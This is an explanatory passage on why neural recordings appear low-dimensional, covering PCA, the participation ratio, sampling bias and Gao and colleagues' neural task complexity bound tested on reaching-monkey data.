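# Task simplicity and the apparent low dimensionality of neural recordings

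## What does it mean to say that neural activity is low-dimensional?

Neuroscientists often describe the activity of a group of neurons by its dimensionality, which is roughly how many numbers are needed to describe what the whole group is doing at a given moment. A recording from 100 neurons yields 100 numbers at every instant, one for each cell. But neurons influence one another, and the activity of many of them rises and falls together. If it does so in only a few fixed combinations, a handful of numbers will reproduce all 100 fairly well, and the activity is low-dimensional. Perich (2026) recounts in *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?* that from the early 2000s onwards, researchers kept finding low-dimensional activity, in circuits from the locust's olfactory system to the premotor and prefrontal cortex of primates. The meaning of this finding is less settled, because it may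 reflect the design of the experiments, in which an animal typically repeats one simple task, as well as something about brains.

### From spikes to a point in space

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. Experimenters record the spikes of many neurons at once with electrode arrays, or they use calcium imaging, which films the cells through a microscope while a fluorescent indicator lights up with activity. From the spikes they compute each neuron's firing rate, the number of spikes per second, usually smoothed over tens of milliseconds.

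A neuron's response varies each time a condition is repeated, so experimenters average over many repetitions. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, the source of much of this debate, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) analyzed recordings from two monkeys that reached from a central point to one of eight targets. One monkey made about 145 reaches in each direction, and the other made about 220. They aligned the recordings to the start of each movement and averaged them across reaches in the same direction, which gave one smooth firing-rate curve per neuron per direction.

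With trial-averaged activity, only the average matters, so experimenters can pool neurons that they recorded on different days. But averaging also removes whatever varied from one reach to the next for reasons unrelated to the task, such as drifting attention. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, therefore distinguishes the dimensionality of averaged responses, which concerns how neurons represent the conditions of the experiment, from the dimensionality of ongoing activity, which concerns the activity available to the brain from moment to moment. The two are easily confused, but the second can be a good deal higher.

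Either kind of data can be represented geometrically in a state space, which has one axis for each recorded neuron. Position along an axis is that neuron's firing rate, so a single point represents the activity of the whole recorded population at one instant. As a reach unfolds, the point traces a curve. Suppose an experimenter records three neurons, and the third neuron's rate always equals the average of the other two. The curve then stays in a flat plane, and two numbers are enough to locate the point at any time.

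Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such planes when there are a hundred axes and nobody can draw anything. It begins by subtracting each neuron's mean rate, which centres the cloud of points on the origin. It then finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, next the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many directions as neurons. The spread along a direction is its variance. Each direction is a fixed pattern of activity across the population, and the original data are a mixture of these patterns in changing amounts:

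$$x_i(t) \approx \sum_{\alpha=1}^{D} u_i^{\alpha}\, c_\alpha(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$ at time $t$, relative to its mean, $u_i^{\alpha}$ is that neuron's weight in pattern $\alpha$, and $c_\alpha(t)$ is how much of the pattern is present at that time. If a small $D$ gives a good approximation, a few curves $c_\alpha(t)$ can describe hundreds of firing rates.

### Two ways to count

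Researchers using PCA must choose how many directions to count. The most common rule is a variance threshold: take the smallest number of directions whose variances add up to a chosen share of the total. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, give 80 per cent as a common choice, but studies use different thresholds, and the data do not determine which one to use.

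The participation ratio avoids the cut-off. If the PCA variances are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, it is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is 1 when a single direction holds all the variance and $N$ when $N$ directions share it equally. Intermediate cases give values between 1 and $N$, usually not whole numbers.

The number of dimensions in a dataset depends on the rule used to count them. If activity varies along four directions with variances 4, 2, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is (4 + 2 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 2² + 1² + 1²) = 64/22, or about 2.9. The first direction holds 50 per cent of the variance, the first two 75 per cent and the first three 87.5 per cent, so an 80 per cent threshold gives three dimensions and a 90 per cent threshold gives four.

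The agreement between 2.9 and the 80 per cent count is fairly typical. For several common shapes of variance spectrum, Gao and colleagues calculated that a number of directions equal to the participation ratio captures about 80 to 90 per cent of the variance. They preferred the ratio mainly because it is easy to work with mathematically. It can be computed from the covariances between neurons, without finding the PCA directions, as the square of the summed variances of the neurons divided by the sum of the squares of every entry in the covariance matrix. If the neurons vary independently and equally, the off-diagonal entries are zero and the ratio equals the number of neurons. Perfect correlation between neurons makes those entries as large as the variances allow, which lowers the ratio to 1.

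The participation ratio is also biased towards directions with large variance. Adding ten more directions to the example above, each with a variance of 0.1, increases the number of directions in which the data vary from four to fourteen, but raises the ratio only from 2.9 to about 3.7. A low ratio means that a few directions account for most of the variance, but activity may still vary along the others, and the animal may use that variation.

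Sampling matters as well. No experiment records every neuron or shows every stimulus, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived what this does to the count. For $P$ stimuli, $Q$ neurons and a true participation ratio $\gamma$, the measured value is approximately given by

$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

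provided that all three numbers are large and that no stimulus or neuron is much stronger than the others. If the true value is 50, an experiment with 100 stimuli and 100 neurons will report about 25. With a thousand of each it will report about 45. The error comes from terms in the calculation that pair a stimulus or a neuron with itself, and Chun and colleagues correct for it by leaving those terms out.

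Their correction assumes random sampling, and the sampling method also affects the result. *Structure is in the zoom* (2026) describes a recording of 11,311 neurons in mouse primary visual cortex (V1), in which the participation ratio grew as a power of sample size. The exponent was 0.25 when the sample was enlarged by adding random stimuli, 0.30 by adding stimulus directions in angular order, and 0.35 by adding neighbouring neurons, so doubling the sample multiplied the participation ratio by about 1.19 in the first case and 1.27 in the last.

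### Three meanings of "dimension"

So far we have counted straight directions. People also use the "dimensionality" of a recording to mean two other things, and many disagreements come from confusing these meanings.

The ambient dimension is the number of recorded neurons, which is also the number of axes in the state space. It reflects the equipment more than the brain. The embedding dimension is the number of straight directions needed to contain the activity, which PCA estimates. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the neural manifold, the surface where the activity lies, which may be curved. Perich illustrates the difference between embedding and intrinsic dimension with a paper crane. A sheet of paper is still two-dimensional after it is folded, because two coordinates are enough to locate any word printed on it. But the crane takes up three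 dimensions of space, so locating its wings in that space takes three coordinates.

His example from the brain is a set of grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires whenever the animal stands at one of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded these cells in rats running about an open box. For one group of 149 cells, they first applied PCA and kept six directions, which held a particularly large share of the variance. They then used a method that can unfold curved surfaces, and the points fell on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. To check this result, they counted holes. A torus is one connected piece with two circular holes and one enclosed cavity, and the activity of all six groups of grid cells they examined had these features.

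Two angles locate a point on a torus, one the long way round and one the short way, so the intrinsic dimension here is two. The ambient dimension, which is simply a count, is 149, and the embedding dimension is about six. Perich regards all three as valid answers and none as the best, which seems right. But the embedding dimension is less firm than the other two, because it depends on a judgement about where the variance becomes small enough to drop.

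The gap between the two structural measures can be much wider than that. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes a family of "deformed spheres" on which each point can be located with $d$ coordinates, although the surface doesn't fit in a flat space of fewer than $2d$ dimensions. In principle there is no limit, since even a closed loop, with an intrinsic dimension of one, can twist through as many straight directions as there are neurons.

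### Why the estimates go wrong

Something like that twisted loop arises easily in a brain, for example in a population where each neuron fires for a narrow range of headings. As the animal turns through a full circle, one set of neurons falls silent while the next becomes active. A single angle describes the population's activity, but the pattern for north shares almost no active cells with the pattern for south or east, so the loop extends along one axis after another. PCA can fit only flat spaces, so it needs many dimensions to contain the loop. Its answer is correct as the embedding dimension but too high if read as the number of variables that the neurons encode. De and Chaudhuri (2023) state the general point in the title of their paper, *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*.

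In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021) measured the size of the error. They simulated recordings with a known dimensionality of six by mixing six independent signals, with the firing statistics of monkey motor cortex, into 96 channels. When the mixing was linear, every method they tried gave the correct answer. They then passed each channel through a steep exponential function, which curved the flat six-dimensional space. The linear methods, including the participation ratio, now overestimated the dimensionality, with errors reaching more than 400 per cent of the true value. Methods designed for curved surfaces still gave estimates close to six.

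The geometric methods have the opposite weakness and underestimate the dimension when it is high. Many of them measure how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows with the radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. Measuring this growth requires close neighbours, but in many dimensions points lie far apart. Altan and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that one such method needs around $10^{d/2}$ samples, which is a thousand for six dimensions and ten billion for twenty. With fewer samples, the neighbourhoods have to be so wide that they extend past the edge of the data, where there are no more points to count. The number of neighbours then grows more slowly, as it would on a lower-dimensional surface. In the artificial recordings, the geometric methods gave estimates that were too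 low once the true dimension passed about ten, and the error increased with the dimension.

Noise, by contrast, raises the estimate, because random fluctuations that differ from channel to channel spread the points in every direction. Noise with only one per cent of the signal's power made the geometric methods overestimate the dimension of curved data by about 200 per cent. A low intrinsic dimension from a short recording of complicated behaviour is therefore weak evidence of simplicity, and a high count from PCA is weak evidence against it.

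### The survey of twenty experiments

Even allowing generously for such errors, the published counts are very small. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, called low dimensionality an almost universal result of experiments that control behaviour tightly and average over trials. Two years later, Gao and colleagues surveyed the evidence from 20 experiments. The recordings came from macaques, rodents and insects, and covered olfactory, visual, somatosensory, motor, prefrontal and parietal areas, the hippocampus and the brainstem. The tasks involved memory, decisions, stimulus detection or movement.

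Some of the experiments supplied more than one dataset. The highest count was 12 dimensions, in recordings of 993 and 727 units (a unit is a presumed single neuron). One dataset had two dimensions for 632 units, and another had one dimension for 179. The highest ratio of dimensions to units was six to 55, or about 11 per cent. Each count is the number of directions that capture a large share of the variance. That share varied, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking brain areas. The overall pattern hardly depends on such details, since moving a threshold from 80 to 90 per cent would still leave far fewer dimensions than units.

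Whether such numbers count as "low" is partly a matter of taste. Humphries cites a recording of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, in which 128 components explained about 86 per cent of the variance that the neurons reliably shared. The researchers who made the recording described this activity as high-dimensional, but Humphries notes that 128 is about one per cent of the possible maximum.

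Some reduction was to be expected, because the motor cortex has tens of millions of neurons and controls at most a few hundred muscles, so a lot of its activity has to be redundant. But a few curves regularly accounted for most of the recorded activity, and these curves often made sense as steps in a computation. This was surprising because the mammalian circuits in question contain between a million and a billion neurons, with dense connections that keep changing, and they support everything the animal can do. Experimenters also sample only a minute fraction of these cells, deep in the brain and many steps from the senses or the muscles. Either the circuits were far simpler than their anatomy suggested, or something about the experiments made them look simpler than they were.

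Neural activity may look low-dimensional because the task is simple. If a monkey reaches to only eight targets, for just over half a second each time, and its neurons respond smoothly to changes in time and direction, then the activity can spread into few dimensions. Gao and colleagues turned this idea into an upper bound on dimensionality, which they call neural task complexity. In the Simons Foundation article *The Dimension Question*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris said the link between simple tasks and low-dimensional data was "obvious in retrospect, but no one had said it".

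Another possibility is that the connections among the neurons permit only certain joint patterns of activity, whatever the animal is doing. The torus of the grid cells looks like an example, since Gardner and colleagues found it again in most of their groups of cells while the rats slept.

The recording could also be the limit. With too few neurons, too few stimuli or too short a session, most of the dimensions would never show up in the data, and trial averaging would remove others. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If the recording is the limit, more neurons or longer sessions should reveal more dimensions. If the task is the limit, extra neurons will add very few dimensions and a richer task will add many. If the circuit is the limit, the number of dimensions should stay low even with more extensive recordings and a richer task.

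## How can a simple task limit the dimensionality of recorded activity?

A trajectory in state space takes time to change direction. If a recording is short and the activity changes slowly, the trajectory can turn only a few times and will occupy few dimensions, however many neurons the experimenter records. Gao and Ganguli outlined this argument in 2015, and Gao and colleagues proved it in 2017 and tested it on data from the two reaching monkeys. Their bound, neural task complexity (NTC), is an upper limit on the participation ratio of trial-averaged activity.

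### One reach in one direction

A recording of a monkey reaching to a single target might last for a time $T$ of 600 milliseconds. Activity patterns a few milliseconds apart are almost the same, and they become less alike as the gap grows. The correlation length in time, $\tau$, is the gap at which the pattern has changed appreciably. In one of the monkeys it was 126 milliseconds. The pattern therefore has time to change appreciably about 600/126, or 4.8, times, and each change can add at most one new dimension.

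Turning this estimate into a bound requires an exact definition of $\tau$. Gao and colleagues measured how the correlation between activity patterns falls as the time between them increases, and found a curve close to a Gaussian (a bell curve), $\rho(\Delta t) = e^{-(\Delta t/\tau)^2}$. On this definition, $\tau$ is the gap at which the correlation has dropped to about 37 per cent. If the correlation depends only on the gap between two moments, and the recording is much longer than $\tau$, the participation ratio is approximately

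$$PR \approx \frac{T}{\int \rho(\Delta t)^2\, d\Delta t}$$

For the Gaussian curve, the integral equals $\tau\sqrt{\pi/2}$, so the participation ratio is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\; T/\tau$, or about 0.80 $T/\tau$. For this monkey, the ratio is 3.8. If the correlation fell exponentially, the constant would be 1 instead of 0.80.

The constant also depends on how researchers define $\tau$. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, define it as the integral, which makes the constant 1 for a curve of any shape. The monkey's $\tau$ then rises from 126 to 158 milliseconds, and the answer is still 3.8. They point out that papers on dimensionality usually give the duration of the behaviour but leave out the correlation length, so readers can't work out how many dimensions to expect.

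The approximation slightly underestimates the participation ratio for short recordings. With a Gaussian curve and a $T/\tau$ of 4.8, the exact value is about 4.1. The error is small compared with the gap between four dimensions and a hundred neurons, but it matters when a measured value is close to the bound.

### Adding more parameters

If the monkey reaches to targets all around a circle, two numbers specify each moment of the task, the time $t$ since the recording began and the direction $\theta$ of the reach. Their possible values form a cylinder, with time running along its length and direction around it. Each point on the cylinder has its own trial-averaged activity pattern, so the neural manifold is a copy of the cylinder, bent through state space. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is two, but a flat subspace that contains it may need many more dimensions.

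The argument about time also applies to direction. Neurons in motor cortex respond to a range of neighbouring directions, so two reaches must differ by a minimum angle to evoke appreciably different patterns of activity. This angle, the correlation length in direction $\Delta$, is roughly the average width of the neurons' tuning curves, which plot firing rate against reach direction. A full circle is $2\pi$ radians, so at any one time the activity can span about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\; 2\pi/\Delta$ dimensions across all directions.

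The total is largest if the activity explores time and direction independently, in which case the two numbers multiply:

$$NTC = \left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{T}{\tau}\right)\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{2\pi}{\Delta}\right) = \frac{4T}{\tau\Delta}$$

A task with $K$ parameters has one such factor for each. If parameter $k$ covers a range $L_k$ and the activity has a correlation length $\lambda_k$ along it, then

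$$NTC = C\,\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{L_k}{\lambda_k}$$

With Gaussian correlations, the constant $C$ is $(2/\pi)^{K/2}$, which is about 0.80 for one parameter, 0.64 for two and 0.51 for three. The participation ratio $D$ of a recording from $M$ neurons then satisfies

$$D \le \min(M,\, NTC)$$

The limit of $M$ is there because activity cannot occupy more dimensions than the state space has axes.

The design of the experiment sets the ranges $L_k$, and the neurons determine the correlation lengths $\lambda_k$. Because the factors multiply, adding a parameter can raise the NTC much more than widening the range of an existing one. Making the reach 50% longer raises the NTC by 50%, while adding a parameter that spans five correlation lengths multiplies it by four.

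De and Chaudhuri found the same dependence by starting from tuning curves. They considered a population in which every neuron has a Gaussian tuning curve of width $\sigma$, centred on a different point of a circular variable such as heading. The number of PCA directions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance is then about $0.44/\sigma$, with $\sigma$ measured as a fraction of the circle. A width of 0.2 gives about two directions, and a width of 0.075 gives about six. The number of directions grows exponentially with the number of variables. For eight variables it exceeds 600,000, even with broad tuning, if there are enough neurons to fill the space. A task with several continuous parameters could therefore have a limit too high to explain why recordings are low-dimensional.

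### Separate stimuli

Many experiments have no continuous parameter. An experimenter might present 20 unrelated odours and average each neuron's response to each one, which gives 20 points in state space. For $P$ stimuli, the NTC is $P$, because $P$ points cannot span more than $P$ dimensions (or $P-1$, once PCA has subtracted the mean).

Gao and colleagues regard this bound as trivial and suggest comparing the data with random patterns instead. If every stimulus evoked an unrelated random pattern across the $M$ recorded neurons, the participation ratio would be

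$$PR_{\text{random}} = \frac{P}{1 + P/M}$$

If the true dimensionality is unlimited, the sampling formula of Chun and colleagues gives a measured dimensionality of about 18 for 20 odours and 200 neurons. If the measured value is far lower, the responses resemble one another more than random patterns would, perhaps because the circuit confines them to a few dimensions or because the odours are alike. If it is higher, the circuit may be making the responses more distinct.

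Some experiments seem to come close to the limit. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* cites work by Rigotti and colleagues in which the dimensionality of evoked activity was roughly equal to the number of task conditions, using a different measure from the participation ratio. When that happens, the measured dimensionality mainly reflects how many conditions the experimenter included.

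### Why the bound holds

Researchers usually compute the participation ratio from a table of covariances between neurons. Gao and colleagues used a different table, which compares the activity patterns at every pair of task moments, where a moment is a particular time in a reach in a particular direction. Both tables have the same nonzero PCA variances, apart from a common scale factor that cancels out of the ratio. If $C_{ab}$ is the similarity between the patterns at moments $a$ and $b$, then

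$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_a C_{aa}\right)^2}{\sum_{a,b} C_{ab}^2}$$

The numerator of the participation ratio $D$ contains only the diagonal entries of the table, which compare each moment with itself, while the denominator contains the square of every entry. Shrinking the off-diagonal entries without changing the diagonal therefore raises $D$. The proof simplifies the table step by step, removing structure from the data, and shows that no step can lower $D$.

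One step is to set the similarities between distant moments to zero. For example, oscillating activity returns to the same patterns in every cycle. If we remove the similarity between different cycles, the table of similarities describes a trajectory that changes just as smoothly but never revisits earlier patterns, so it explores more dimensions.

Another step is to average all the entries that share the same time gap. In real data, activity may change quickly at the start of a movement and slowly near the end, but after averaging, the similarity between two moments depends only on the gap between them. Replacing unequal numbers with their average always reduces the sum of their squares. For example, the squares of 0.8 and 0.2 sum to 0.68, but replacing both numbers with 0.5 reduces the sum to 0.50. Averaging can also change the diagonal entries, but it keeps their total the same, so the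 numerator does not change.

A table of similarities between three moments shows the effect. Its diagonal entries are all 1, and the similarity is 0.8 between the first two moments, 0.2 between the last two, and 0.1 between the first and the last. Without subtracting the mean, the participation ratio is 9/4.38, or 2.05. Replacing both 0.8 and 0.2 with their average, 0.5, raises it to 9/4.02, or 2.24. Then changing the 0.1 to 0 raises it to 9/4, or 2.25.

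For tasks with more than one parameter, Gao and colleagues also replaced the full table with a product of smaller tables, such as one for time and one for direction. They built the smaller tables with a projection that cannot increase the sum of squares. The participation ratio of the product equals the product of the smaller tables' participation ratios, which is why the factors in the NTC multiply.

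The simplified dataset keeps only the range of each parameter and how smoothly the activity varies along it. The NTC is the participation ratio of this dataset, so the participation ratio of the original data cannot exceed it. This guarantee applies when the NTC is computed directly from the simplified dataset. The formula $4T/(\tau\Delta)$ also relies on a fitted Gaussian curve and on the approximation for long recordings, so it gives an estimate of the bound.

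### Too few neurons, a simple task or a constrained circuit

Comparing the participation ratio $D$ with the number of recorded neurons $M$ and with the NTC helps to show whether the recording, the task or the circuit limits the dimensionality. If $D$ is close to $M$ and far below the NTC, the experimenter has probably recorded too few neurons. If $D$ is close to the NTC and far below $M$, the task is the limit, given how smoothly the activity varies. If $D$ is far below both, the simplicity of the task and the smoothness of the activity do not explain the low dimensionality. Gao and colleagues argue that only in this last case can one infer that the circuit imposes a further constraint.

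They simulated activity that reaches the bound by giving each of 1,000 neurons its own random but smooth response to two task parameters. Each parameter had a range of 100 arbitrary units, and the correlation lengths were 12 and 20, which makes the NTC about 26. The participation ratio was also 26. Smooth but otherwise random responses are therefore enough to reach the bound, without any special organisation.

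In a second simulation, the participation ratio was 40, well below both the NTC and the number of neurons. The network had 400 neurons and 400 activity patterns arranged in a chain, with each pattern spread across many neurons. At every time step, a pattern kept 0.3 of its own activity, received 0.7 of the activity of the pattern before it, and took in fresh random input. Activity built up along the chain, so the patterns near the end had much more variance than those near the start and dominated the participation ratio. But the activity of single neurons changed quickly, with a correlation length of only 7.8 time steps in a run of 800. The correlations fell exponentially, so the constant was 1 and the NTC was 800/7.8, or about 102.

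### The reaching monkeys

Gao and colleagues then tested which case applied to the recordings from the two monkeys, H and G. The electrodes were in motor and premotor cortex, which plan and control movement. The 600 milliseconds ran from 250 milliseconds before the hand began to move until 350 milliseconds after.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons, $M$ | 109 | 42 |
| Correlation length in time, $\tau$ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
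| Correlation length in direction, $\Delta$ | 1.82 rad (104°) | 1.91 rad (109°) |
| Factor for time | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Factor for direction | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Participation ratio, $D$ | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| $D$ / NTC | 0.68 | 0.53 |

For monkey H, the NTC is $4 \times 600/(126 \times 1.82) \approx 10.5$, less than a tenth of the number of recorded neurons. For monkey G, it is about a fifth. In both animals the participation ratio is much closer to the NTC than to $M$, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the task and the smoothness of the activity were enough to explain the low dimensionality, and that activity in motor cortex was about as high-dimensional as those two constraints allowed.

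That conclusion depends on treating 53 per cent of the maximum as close to it. Gao and colleagues defend this standard by comparison with information theory, in which the entropy of a neuron's spikes limits the information they can carry. One well-studied visual neuron in the fly carries about 90 bits per second out of a possible 180, and neuroscientists consider it highly efficient. But the amplifying network, their example of activity far below the maximum, reaches 39 per cent. Monkey G's figure is nearer to that network's than to the random smooth manifold's, and the theory has no cut-off for deciding when a circuit constraint is present.

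How the data were prepared also affects the participation ratio. At each instant, Gao and colleagues subtracted the average response across the eight directions, so the ratio measures only how activity differs between reaches. This subtraction usually removes a lot, since at least half of the variance in primate reaching tasks is similar across movements, according to *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats* (2026). The values of 7.1 and 4.6 therefore describe only part of motor cortex activity during a reach.

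### Dropping neurons and shortening reaches

If the task limits dimensionality, discarding neurons should barely change the participation ratio, and shrinking the task should reduce it in proportion. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the same recordings. They cut out segments 100 to 600 milliseconds long, each from a reach in a single direction, and plotted each segment's participation ratio against its own $T/\tau$. They also measured the participation ratio across the eight directions at one instant at a time. The correlation length in direction varied naturally during the reach, so they could compare a range of values of $2\pi/\Delta$.

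In both analyses, the points stayed close to the predicted line, even when the researchers discarded a third or two thirds of monkey H's neurons, or half of monkey G's. The researchers therefore predicted that recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in macaque motor cortex during this task would still give a participation ratio of no more than 10.5 or 8.6.

The result with fewer neurons is good evidence that the number of electrodes was not the limit. The result with shorter segments is weaker evidence because the participation ratio had little room to vary, rising only from about 1 for the shortest segments to about 4 for a full reach in one direction. Zhao and colleagues re-examined these measurements and calculated that, at the longest durations, the values their theory allows cover a range of only about three dimensions. They concluded that the recordings are too short to tell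 different kinds of circuit apart, and found even a randomly connected network can produce values as low as the monkeys'. Any population of neurons whose activity changes smoothly will gain dimensions at roughly this rate over such a short time, whether or not the neurons influence one another.

Both tests also made the task smaller, and the more interesting prediction is about making it larger. Gao and colleagues worked out what the theory implies for a monkey that reaches to every point on a sphere around its shoulder. They assumed that reaches would still take 600 milliseconds and that the correlation lengths would equal the averages from the two monkeys, 136 milliseconds and 1.865 radians. Two angles now specify the direction, so there are three parameters:

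$$NTC = \left(\frac{2}{\pi}\right)^{3/2} \times \frac{600}{136} \times \frac{2\pi}{1.865} \times \frac{2\pi}{1.865} \approx 25.4$$

This would limit the dimensionality to about 25, however many neurons the experimenter recorded. But the calculation varies both angles over a full circle, which covers the sphere twice. One angle should cover only half a circle, from pole to pole, and the same formula then gives about 13. That is only slightly above monkey H's 10.5 for reaches in a plane, so an experiment designed to show a large rise in dimensionality would need more than an extra direction of reach.

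*Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* reports that, while a monkey waited to reach, premotor neurons mostly encoded three quantities: the horizontal and vertical position of the target and the maximum speed of the hand. It suggests that the low dimensionality might result from the task, and that obstacles, mazes or sequences of reaches would reveal more dimensions. The study of flying bats later found a dimensionality several times higher than in constrained motor tasks, although the differences in species and type of movement could also explain this.

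### A simple task or smooth activity?

The name "neural task complexity" can mislead, because half of the formula describes the neurons. If monkey H's activity had changed half as fast, with a $\tau$ of 252 milliseconds, its NTC would have been 5.2 instead of 10.5 for the same task. A small NTC therefore means that the task covers a small range relative to the smoothness of the activity, but we can't tell from the NTC alone whether the task or the smoothness is responsible. Ganguli likewise told the Simons Foundation that dimensionality depends on how the brain encodes a task as well as on the task's complexity.

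Brain areas differ widely in this respect. De and Chaudhuri note that some place cells in the rat hippocampus, which fire when the animal is in a particular location, are active in less than one per cent of a large enclosure. The same walk across a room could therefore have a high NTC in the hippocampus and a low one in an area with broad tuning.

Neural activity may be smooth for several reasons. A limb has mass and moves gradually, so the signals that control it may not need to change any faster. Connections between neurons can also sustain a pattern of activity after its cause has gone. Perich lists these recurrent connections and the dynamics they produce, along with the simplicity of laboratory tasks, as constraints on dimensionality. In the formula, recurrent connections would increase the correlation length. The experimenters' processing also smooths the data, but Gao and colleagues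 used a filter of only 20 milliseconds, which is too short to account for a $\tau$ of 126.

One way to separate the two causes is to widen the task and measure the correlation lengths again. Suppose a monkey learns to reach over twice the original range of distances. If the neurons respond as they did before, the correlation length along that parameter stays the same and the NTC doubles. But if their tuning curves stretch to cover the new range, the correlation length doubles too and the NTC does not change. Cutting segments out of an existing recording cannot distinguish these outcomes, because the animal never performs a different task.

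### Is the argument circular?

Gao and colleagues argue that computing the correlation lengths and the participation ratio from the same recordings does not force them to agree. The theorem guarantees that $D$ cannot exceed the NTC, but it doesn't guarantee that $D$ will come close. In their amplifying network, the participation ratio is less than half the NTC, even though they simulated more than enough neurons. Finding real activity near the bound therefore reveals something about the brain that the theorem does not guarantee.

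This reply seems right about constraints that lower $D$ and leave the NTC high. The comparison could have shown that the monkeys' activity was confined to two dimensions when smoothness allowed ten, and it did not. But a circuit that makes its own activity change slowly lowers both $D$ and the NTC. The data would then lie close to the bound and would be classified under the theory as limited by the task, even though a faster circuit would have used more dimensions for the same reach. The monkeys' data are therefore evidence against a strong circuit constraint beyond smoothness, but they don't show how much of the smoothness itself is due to the circuit.

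Gao and colleagues also argue that the theory can help plan experiments before the correlation lengths have been measured. An experimenter can take these lengths from similar recordings and deliberately use short ones to get a cautious, high estimate of the maximum dimensionality. This avoids circularity because the prediction comes before the data. It is also a stricter test than the original, since the prediction fails if the neurons change their tuning when the task changes.

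### How far the bound extends

The bound applies only to trial-averaged activity, and averaging may remove substantial variation. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* reports that ongoing activity without a stimulus occupied more dimensions than stimulus-evoked activity. A low NTC for a task therefore does not limit the dimensionality of the same neurons' activity between trials. The theory implies that experiments should be more complex, but Gao and Ganguli observe that richer tasks make averaging harder because a freely behaving animal may rarely return to the same state. This makes the theory's main quantity difficult to measure in such experiments.

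Predictions about unrecorded neurons also assume that these neurons resemble the recorded ones. If an electrode array covers only a patch of cortex where neurons have broad tuning, a larger array might reach cells with narrower tuning. The correlation lengths would then fall and the ceiling on dimensionality would rise. Differences between cell types could cause the same problem, as could recording from several brain areas. Gao and colleagues therefore restrict the theory to a single area whose neurons are well mixed, and they suggest that the motor, prefrontal and parietal cortices are of this kind. The prediction about 500 million neurons depends on this assumption, and discarding neurons from one array cannot test it.

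The choice of conditions also limits the dimensionality that can be measured. The formula treats direction as a continuous circle, but the monkeys reached to only eight targets, 45 degrees apart. This spacing is less than half of the measured correlation length, so eight targets should be enough to trace broad tuning curves, but they would miss any finer variation between neighbouring targets. *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* describes a general "sampling obstacle", in which the recovered manifold depends on the structure of the task as well as on the number of recorded cells. A continuous variable such as heading is easier to sample thoroughly than a large collection of separate images, because a turning animal passes through every intermediate heading.

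Pitkow and Angelaki (2017), in *How the Brain Might Work*, extend the theory to argue that the low-dimensional signals found in the brain may be an artefact of overly simple tasks, such as repeated choices between two options. Many standard tasks, they argue, need so little computation that they could hide much of what brains can do. The theorem supports part of this claim, because no circuit can produce high-dimensional average activity in a task with a low NTC. It does not show that the same circuit would use many more dimensions if the task allowed it. Gao and colleagues calculated the NTC for only one task in two monkeys. They offered task simplicity as a natural hypothesis for the low dimensionality in the other experiments they surveyed, but testing it would require the correlation lengths from each of those recordings.

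## Does recording more neurons reveal more dimensions?

The ceiling set by neural task complexity does not depend on the number of electrodes, so extra neurons should eventually stop adding dimensions, but only after the number of neurons exceeds the neural task complexity. Under the sampling formula of Chun and colleagues, an experiment with plenty of conditions will measure about half of the true participation ratio if it records only as many neurons as that ratio, and about 91 per cent if it records ten times as many. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the measured dimensionality levelled off once the neurons outnumbered the true dimensions by about ten to one. Monkey H's recordings had 109 neurons, about 15 times its participation ratio of 7.1, and monkey G's had 42, about nine times its participation ratio of 4.6.

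If small samples of neurons are misleading, much of what neuroscientists have concluded from them is in doubt. The number of neurons that experimenters can record at once had doubled every 7.4 years since the 1960s. Gao and colleagues calculated that, at this rate, it would be another 100 to 200 years before experimenters could record all the relevant cells in a mammalian circuit.

### Why a sample of neurons can be enough

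A recording can have the right number of dimensions and still give the wrong shape. To trust the shape of a trajectory, researchers need the distances between its points to be about right. The squared distance between activity patterns $a$ and $b$ in a circuit of $N$ neurons is

$$\lVert x^a - x^b \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(x_i^a - x_i^b\right)^2$$

An experimenter who records $M$ of the $N$ neurons can add up only $M$ of these terms, but can multiply the result by $N/M$ to estimate the whole sum. As in an opinion poll, almost any random sample gives roughly the right answer, provided the difference between the two patterns is spread over many neurons.

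The estimate fails if two activity patterns differ in only a few neurons. Suppose an experimenter records 100 of a circuit's 10,000 neurons. If the patterns differ equally in every neuron, every possible sample gives the right distance. If they differ in only one neuron, 99 per cent of samples miss it and give a distance of zero, while the other 1 per cent give ten times the true distance.

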